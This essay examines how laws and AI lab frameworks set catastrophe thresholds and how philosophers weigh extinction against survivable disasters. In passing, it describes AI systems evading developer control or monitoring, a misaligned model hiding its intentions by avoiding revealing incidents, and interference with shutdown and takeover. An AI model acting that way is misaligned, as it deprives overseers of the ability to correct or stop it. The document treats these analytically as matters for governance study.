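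Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed thresholds. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, and counted only harm that an AI model directly caused. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy required specific safeguards at each level of capability, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional promise. The current version, 3.4, cited here as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and centres on risk reports, with provisions for outside review, and on a roadmap for safety work. The old safety levels now appear in an appendix.

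| | Severity test | One incident? | Causation | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property | Yes | "Materially contribute" | Publish a framework, assess risks, report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Yes | Same as California | Nearly the same as California |
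| EU AI Act and Code | Significant effect on the EU market, with no number | No | Risk specific to the most capable models | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Model opens or widens a route to the harm | Safeguards before release, or during development |
| Anthropic | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples (2023 version) | No | "Directly caused" (2023 version) | Risk reports and a safety roadmap |
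| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no number in the definition | No | Heightened risk without safeguards | Mitigation plan for each capability level |

The legal and corporate definitions have begun to merge. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit the laws of California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, which combines the EU's term with wording mostly from California.

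### Why the legal line is so low

A court can count 51 casualties and estimate the cost of a ruined power station, but it can't establish that a civilisation will never recover, and no court would exist after an extinction. A judge might also have to decide, before any harm occurs, whether a risk was "foreseeable and material". Experts could testify about how a terrorist might use a model to make a toxin, but for extinction the judge would have to choose between forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

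This argument is only partly about harm, because a developer breaks SB 53 by failing to publish its framework, follow it or make required reports, whether or not anyone dies. A law with a threshold at extinction could in principle impose the same requirements. The US Congress included an extinction threshold in its 2022 Act, but that Act requires a government report and places no duties on AI companies.

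A low threshold also lets regulators learn from smaller incidents. If incidents became a third as common with each tenfold rise in the death toll, there would be about 340 incidents with more than 50 deaths for every one with more than 10 million. A regulator who studied only the largest would have almost no data and would probably get it too late. Bostrom's objection to trial and error applies to the final disaster but not to the smaller ones that might come first.

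That reasoning works for dangers that vary in size, such as cyberattacks and epidemics, but it is less reassuring for an AI takeover. An AI hiding its intentions would have good reason to avoid small incidents that would expose it, so regulators might see nothing between ordinary accidents and a complete loss of control.

The low threshold is also less burdensome than it appears, because one safeguard can work at many levels of severity. A company that prevents its model from helping to make a pathogen has reduced the chance of 60 deaths and of 60 million. Preventing theft of the model does the same. Legislators don't need to settle how bad the worst case would be before they require such measures.

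### The same duty for 51 casualties and for extinction

Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident with 60 deaths, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is 0.06 for the first and 8.2 million for the second, but both models meet California's threshold and their developers have the same legal duties. A company with limited staff may spend most of its effort on the first danger, which is easier to study and to describe in a published framework.

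Supporters of the present laws can reply that companies may add tiers. SB 53 allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" in a company's framework, and the EU Code requires tiers for its four named risks. The Code also directs companies to consider severity, so they could require worse outcomes to be much less likely.

The existing tiers mostly rank capabilities. OpenAI's High and Critical levels both refer to the same severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. A model moves up a level when it adds more to the danger, so its level doesn't distinguish between a potential 5,000 deaths and 5 billion.

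Under a tiered system, worse outcomes would trigger stricter duties. For example, a law might require a published assessment above 50 casualties, and a regulator's permission above 10 million or for any permanent loss of control. But the same ability can lead to all of these outcomes. Someone with expert help might make a disease that infects one building or one that spreads around the world, and a test of the model may not distinguish between them. Regulators could classify a model by the worst outcome that is at least, say, 1 in 100,000 likely, but they would then be back to forecasting very small probabilities, which people do badly.

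### How the rules measure loss of control

California's law lists evading the control of a developer or user as one of the ways to cause a catastrophic risk, but the threshold is still more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of lost property. The incident-reporting rules have a lower threshold, and a developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

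A peaceful takeover would be difficult to classify. If AI systems seized companies and bank accounts worth more than $1 billion, lawyers could argue that this was a "loss of property". But if people willingly gave up the same assets to AI systems over 30 years, it would be hard to identify any incident.

The EU Code treats loss of control as a separate risk, with no minimum number of casualties. Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to include the danger that a misaligned model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify, or shut it down.

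OpenAI treats speed as one sign that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement. The model meets this criterion if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Speed is easier to measure than control, but it doesn't measure control, since people might lose control of a slow process or keep control of a fast one with good monitoring.

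These tests concern a particular model and the people running it. The EU's definition of loss of control covers both an engineer who can't shut down a model for an afternoon and humanity permanently losing the ability to shut it down. Two of the texts partly distinguish these cases by including whether harm can be undone in their criteria. The Code lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as one of the features that help make a risk systemic, and OpenAI tracks a danger only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. However, neither text requires more of a company when the harm would be permanent.

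### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). On 30 November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*.

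Amodei's plan has five parts, and their triggers differ:

| Proposed rule | What triggers it | Harm or capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Starting to train or internally use a new frontier model | Capability |
| Disclosure of serious incidents (part of the first rule) | An incident | Harm |
| Outside testing, with power to block a model | An "unacceptable risk to the public" | Forecast of harm |
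| Evaluators inside companies | Being a frontier company | Capability |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | "Significantly greater capabilities" | Capability |
| Limits on the pace of the whole industry | Capabilities rising without matching gains in safety | Capability, relative to safeguards |

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has begun with 14 days of its own. During that time its staff can still use the model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day period could get longer. A waiting period can be enforced without agreement on the probability of extinction, but someone must decide which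 improvements are "significant".

Altman and Brockman would rather do without superintelligence than develop it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If permanent, that loss of control would be close to what Ord means by an existential catastrophe. They justify their plan as a way to avoid this outcome, but its thresholds are based on capability. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

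They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each word that comes next. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

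Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives one number, but it is only distantly related to the outcome that worries Altman and Brockman. Developers can train a model to be much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and the score does not show whether a model hides what it is doing. Altman and Brockman's suggestion for the first limit is more relevant, because it would set a threshold for control itself, based on whether people can still monitor what models do. A model could fail that test before it harmed anyone.

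Neither plan yet sets a threshold that a regulator could apply. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called their principles a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is fair as long as companies choose both the limits and the proof, but too harsh if they have to prove their safeguards work. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei would give the government power to stop a model under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Officials would still have to decide what makes a risk unacceptable, and they should not treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of 51 casualties the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction.

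## How much depends on where the line is drawn?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two steps is larger. He thought the second step, from 99 to 100 per cent, was "very much greater", although it would raise the death toll by only about 1 per cent. He expected most people to choose the first step.

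If Parfit was right, a danger that would probably leave survivors, such as nuclear war, can matter less than a less likely one that might kill everyone. Where analysts draw the line can then determine which danger gets funded. The line matters much less if there is enough money for both, or if people who might live in the future count for little.

### Counting people who have not been born

Parfit's reason was that the future could be very long. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a single day, the 5,000 years of civilisation so far would take up less than half a second.

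Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would count the lost happiness of everyone who could have lived. Other people think the sum of happiness has little value and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world. For them, extinction would be terrible because the greatest achievements are probably still to come. A person can therefore accept Parfit's ranking without believing that adding people in itself makes the world better.

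Sagan (1983) had estimated this loss a year earlier in *Foreign Affairs*. Some people had argued that killing everyone was only about ten times worse than killing several hundred million. Sagan replied that they were leaving out everyone who would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay at about five billion, that people would live for a century, and that humanity would last ten million years, which he thought typical of a successful species. On those assumptions, some 500 trillion people were still to come, and extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

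McMahan (1986) made a similar complaint about arguments over nuclear deterrence. People often debated whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communism or die in a war. McMahan objected that this question left out people in other countries and, more importantly, future generations.

Parfit and Sagan both wrote about extinction, and Parfit's ranking assumes that the survivors of the smaller war would recover. If they never recovered, the smaller war would also destroy much of what he valued. Bostrom therefore applied the same reasoning to every existential catastrophe. In 2003 he wrote that for a certain kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". A year earlier he had proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which William MacAskill and Guive Assadi quote in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Under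 this rule, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

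Different groups saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way". These are the shares who thought the step to extinction was larger:

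| Version | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit had guessed correctly. Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. The sterilisation result is weaker evidence for this, because in the American sample its difference from the basic question could have been due to chance.

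The reminder may also have worked because it told participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, which some who answered the basic question may have doubted. Anyone who expects the loss of 80 per cent of humanity to ruin the future has less reason to think extinction is far worse.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and respondents on average rated work to prevent it as somewhat more important than other government spending, such as education and health care. But people devoted to reducing existential risk consistently thought the last step was the larger one. Specialists who give extinction its own category are therefore relying on a judgement that most of the public does not make unprompted.

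Some critics worry that talk of AI extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. Because the experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, they cannot show whether legislators and foundations, whose time and money are limited, neglect one danger when they take up another.

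### A choice between two programmes

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A makes a nuclear war less likely, and Programme B makes an AI takeover less likely. "Permanent ruin" here means extinction or any other permanent loss of most of the future's value. All the percentages are invented:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A war that kills 60% of 8.2 billion people | A takeover that kills 50% |
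| Reduction in the chance of the event | 1 percentage point | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance of permanent ruin if it happens | 1% | 50% |
| Expected deaths averted | 49 million | 4.1 million |
| Reduction in the chance of permanent ruin | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Programme A averts 12 times as many expected deaths as Programme B, but B averts five times as much risk of permanent ruin. If the severity threshold is 10 million deaths, or 10 per cent of humanity, both events are global catastrophes and A is the better choice, whereas B is better under Bostrom's rule.

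Anyone who cares about both measures needs an exchange rate between them. Let *L* be the loss from permanent ruin beyond the immediate deaths, measured in lives. Programme A is then worth 49.2 million lives plus *L*/10,000, and Programme B is worth 4.1 million plus *L*/2,000. The two are equal when *L* is about 113 billion, nearly 14 times the number of people alive today. Sagan's figure of 500 trillion is more than 4,000 times higher than that, so B is worth far more on his figure.

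The choice also depends on a forecast about recovery. If people usually regained control after a takeover, and only 5 per cent of takeovers ended in permanent ruin, B would reduce the chance of ruin by 1 in 20,000, half as much as A. A would then be better on both measures. Researchers disagree about whether people could regain control easily enough to reverse the ranking.

### When present lives are reason enough

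According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, governments may not need to settle where the line is drawn. They argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations do not matter.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley count only events that kill at least five billion people, 500 times the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Using mostly Toby Ord's estimates (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war), they put the chance of such an event at 17 per cent or more over a century. For an American alive today, that means about a 1 per cent risk of dying in such an event over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

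Shulman and Thornley then list measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. These include testing waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and funding research on AI safety. They assume that all this together would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit as follows:

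- At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
- The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of preventing one death is $7 million, which makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7 per cent of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

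The $7 million comes from what people will pay for safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, so on these figures the measures are worth their cost even without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born.

The most doubtful number is the 0.1-point cut, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. A cut of about 0.06 points would only just cover the cost. But Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

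Their calculation also depends on where the line falls, though they don't discuss this. Ord's 10 per cent for AI is the chance of existential catastrophe, which could include a loss of control that nearly everyone survives, but they use it as the chance that at least five billion people die. If only half of Ord's 10 per cent involved that many deaths, the total risk for the century would fall from 17 to about 12 per cent. The $646 billion would not change, because it is based on the 0.1-point cut in risk, but the measures would have to remove a larger share of the risk to achieve that cut.

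Shulman and Thornley accept that a government concerned mainly with the far future would choose somewhat differently. By Ord's estimates, a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely this century as an existential catastrophe caused by one. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save lives but a weaker way to reduce existential risk. With a fixed budget, such a government would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics.

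They expect this to make little difference, because a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already have paid for the best work on AI and pandemics. Measures also achieve less once others are in place. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10 per cent chance of spreading widely and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, which makes the overall risk 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

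The remaining difference is in projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide how much these are worth. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Shulman and Thornley are encouraged by the experiments by Schubert and his co-authors, in which a short reminder changed many people's answers.

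They also think that reducing existential risk at almost any price would be undemocratic as well as unworkable, since it could mean cutting pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk. This is their strongest reason for keeping the far future out of official calculations. Their argument that the choice of line makes little difference fits the present less well, because governments spend far less than $400 billion on these dangers. A foundation choosing between Programmes A and B still has to decide where to draw the line.

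Shulman and Thornley themselves estimate, though, that the nuclear and AI measures would cost at most about $10 billion each over the decade. Nearly all the rest of the spending would go on pandemics. The US government could therefore easily afford both, and would have to choose between preventing nuclear war and preventing an AI takeover only if it budgeted badly.

### How large is the future likely to be?

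The case for choosing Programme B depends on there being very many future people. In 2013, Bostrom made what he considered a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, assuming that one billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years and that each lives for a century. Reducing the chance of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

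Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls this claim misleading. A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving them all, humanity would need to keep the risk per century below about two in a million. Many who share Bostrom's concern put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20 per cent, and cutting it does not reduce the risk in later centuries.

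In a related paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out the consequences with a simple model from Ord. In the model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*. If humanity survives, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. The expected gain from the reduction is the product of the two, *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*.

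In this model, eliminating this century's risk is worth one century of human life and halving it is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. This is still an enormous benefit, but far less than 10¹⁶ lives. The result is also awkward for people who think the danger is high, because a high risk in every century means humanity probably has a short future to protect.

The usual way out is to say that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the high value, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. He assumes a 20 per cent risk per century during the dangerous period and calculates what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life:

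| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to fall so far. Sagan and Ord hoped humanity would grow wiser, but he finds few details about how that would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Settlements on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but perhaps not from a hostile AI that had already taken over the Earth. An economic argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. But that fits dangers caused by consumption better than dangers caused by new technology, and countries have an incentive to leave the spending to one another.

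Thorstad leaves out the important argument that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control the other risks. He says the question is too large for one paper. But many people who worry about AI expect it either to ruin the future or to make it much safer, probably within a century or two, so his assumption of constant risk leaves out the main change they expect. They still need to argue that the later risk would be very low.

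His other objection is based on birth rates, which are below two children per woman in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Demographers Thorstad cites project that if the worldwide average settled at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born. He adds that on such projections, wars and famines in the coming decades might have between a hundredth and a tenth of extinction's effect on the number of future lives. The gap between a survivable catastrophe and extinction would then be far smaller than Sagan's factor of a million.

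These estimates can go straight into the comparison of the two programmes. The values below are expected lives, present and future:

| Future lives lost through permanent ruin | Programme A | Programme B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 million | 4 million | A |
| 4 billion (Bostrom's population, 20% risk per century) | 50 million | 6 million | A |
| 30 billion (birth rates stay low) | 52 million | 19 million | A |
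| 1 trillion (Bostrom's population, 0.1% risk per century) | 149 million | 504 million | B |
| 500 trillion (Sagan) | 50 billion | 250 billion | B |

So a person can give future people exactly the same weight as people alive today and still choose the programme against nuclear war.

But nobody knows the birth rate in the year 3000, and that uncertainty favours B. A 1 in 4,400 chance that Sagan's figure of 500 trillion is right would be enough to bring the expected number of future lives to 113 billion, where the programmes are equal. Thorstad expects people who doubt the population forecasts to still end up with much lower numbers than Bostrom's. That may be so, but the numbers would have to fall very far to change the ranking. Some philosophers object to letting small chances of huge gains decide such questions, since the same reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice for a remote chance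 of a large enough gain.

Thorstad says his models do little to weaken the case for measures whose benefits to people alive today justify their cost, which are the kind Shulman and Thornley recommend. He does not conclude that reducing existential risk is a waste of money.

### Does it matter if nobody else is born?

Person-affecting views reject the count of future lives altogether. On these views, what we owe someone can depend on whether that person exists now or will exist whatever anyone does. Someone who is never born suffers no loss. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive, but going from 99 to 100 per cent dead is only slightly worse, roughly in proportion to the extra deaths, and Programme A is clearly better.

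Parfit raised a serious difficulty for this approach, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that might cause a nuclear disaster centuries from now. The policy also changes how people live, and therefore who meets whom and which children are born. The eventual victims would never have existed without the policy. If their lives were worth living until the disaster, the policy was not worse for them, or for anyone else.

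Parfit was sure something was wrong with the policy but could not find a principle that explained why. He wrote that his conclusion "should if possible be concealed" from people making decisions about nuclear energy.

The problem affects permanent dystopias as well as extinction. If AI systems took control next year, everyone born a century later would owe their existence to the takeover. By the same reasoning, the takeover would not be worse for any of them, as long as their lives were barely worth living. A strict person-affecting view would therefore give little weight to the permanence of a loss of control, even though that permanence is the reason for calling it existential. Its proponents have to accept this or find another way to explain what is wrong with the takeover.

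Thornley objects that person-affecting views make moral duties depend on puzzles about personal identity. These views require us to know whether a person in one possible future is the same person as someone in another. Philosophers disagree about this, especially in imagined cases where one person divides into two, and it seems odd that the duty to prevent a catastrophe should depend on settling the question.

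Someone unsure which approach is right could give some weight to both. If they thought there was a 10 per cent chance that future lives count fully, and accepted Sagan's number, Programme B would rank far higher. But that calculation assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both theories, and MacAskill and Assadi point out that philosophers have no agreed way to compare value across theories.

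### Losses too small to count as existential

MacAskill and Assadi also criticise Bostrom's rule, but they care a great deal about the long-term future. They deny that avoiding existential catastrophe is the only important way to improve it.

They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid one. The subscript 0 means doing nothing and 1 means taking the action:

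change in value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term, the action's existential impact, comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The second, its trajectory impact, comes from making the surviving future better or worse. Bostrom's rule covers only the first.

In their main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later date. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the existential impact is a gain of 1 and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5. The world government lowers expected value from 99 to 95, but under Bostrom's rule we should still create it.

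A loss of 5 per cent is far below any threshold Greaves considered for an existential catastrophe, but losses of that size could still change the choice between the two programmes. Suppose that a nuclear war from which people recovered would leave the world permanently 5 per cent worse, perhaps because it led to harsher governments, and that takeovers short of permanent ruin would do no lasting harm. Programme A would then prevent an expected loss of about 0.06 per cent of the future's value, compared with 0.05 per cent for Programme B. The two would be equal if the permanent loss after a survivable war were just over 4 per cent. Someone who cared only about the far future could therefore prefer to prevent the war, even though the takeover carries more existential risk.

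Bostrom's rule would be safe if such middling losses hardly ever happened. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". It holds that almost every possible future is either close to worthless or very good, and that nothing people do can produce one in between. They consider three arguments for it.

One argument is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach something close to the best possible future. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care. Another argument is that value has an upper limit, so a peaceful world of 100 billion happy people would already be near the maximum. But there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, so some futures could still be far worse than others.

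The third argument is that the best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, which would make any future that missed them nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they point out that different groups might divide up the resources of space, with some using their share well and others badly. The total value of the future could then fall anywhere between the extremes.

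These smaller losses would matter much over millions of years only if they lasted. MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. A dictator who expected to rule for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and by then have AI that could enforce the regime's rules indefinitely. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on any decision that could change the future's expected value by 0.1 per cent or more, including who controls advanced AI and what rights digital minds have.

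One reply is that few permanent losses would be as small as 5 per cent. Most arrangements that could be locked in and keep humanity from the best outcomes might leave a future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves. If the world government reduced the future's value by 95 per cent instead of 5, it would be correct to reject it under Bostrom's rule.

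This makes the rule work in many cases, but only if the best futures are vastly better than merely good ones, and MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about that. Someone who thinks a free, peaceful and fairly prosperous world already achieves most of what matters will expect many small permanent losses that the rule leaves out.

Another defence is that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, which does not have to be right every time. Rival governments might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values and institutions should last for ever. That is a good reason for treaties to concentrate on avoiding extinction and permanent collapse. This reasoning is less useful to the governments in the example, because by setting up the world government they would be deciding which institutions last.
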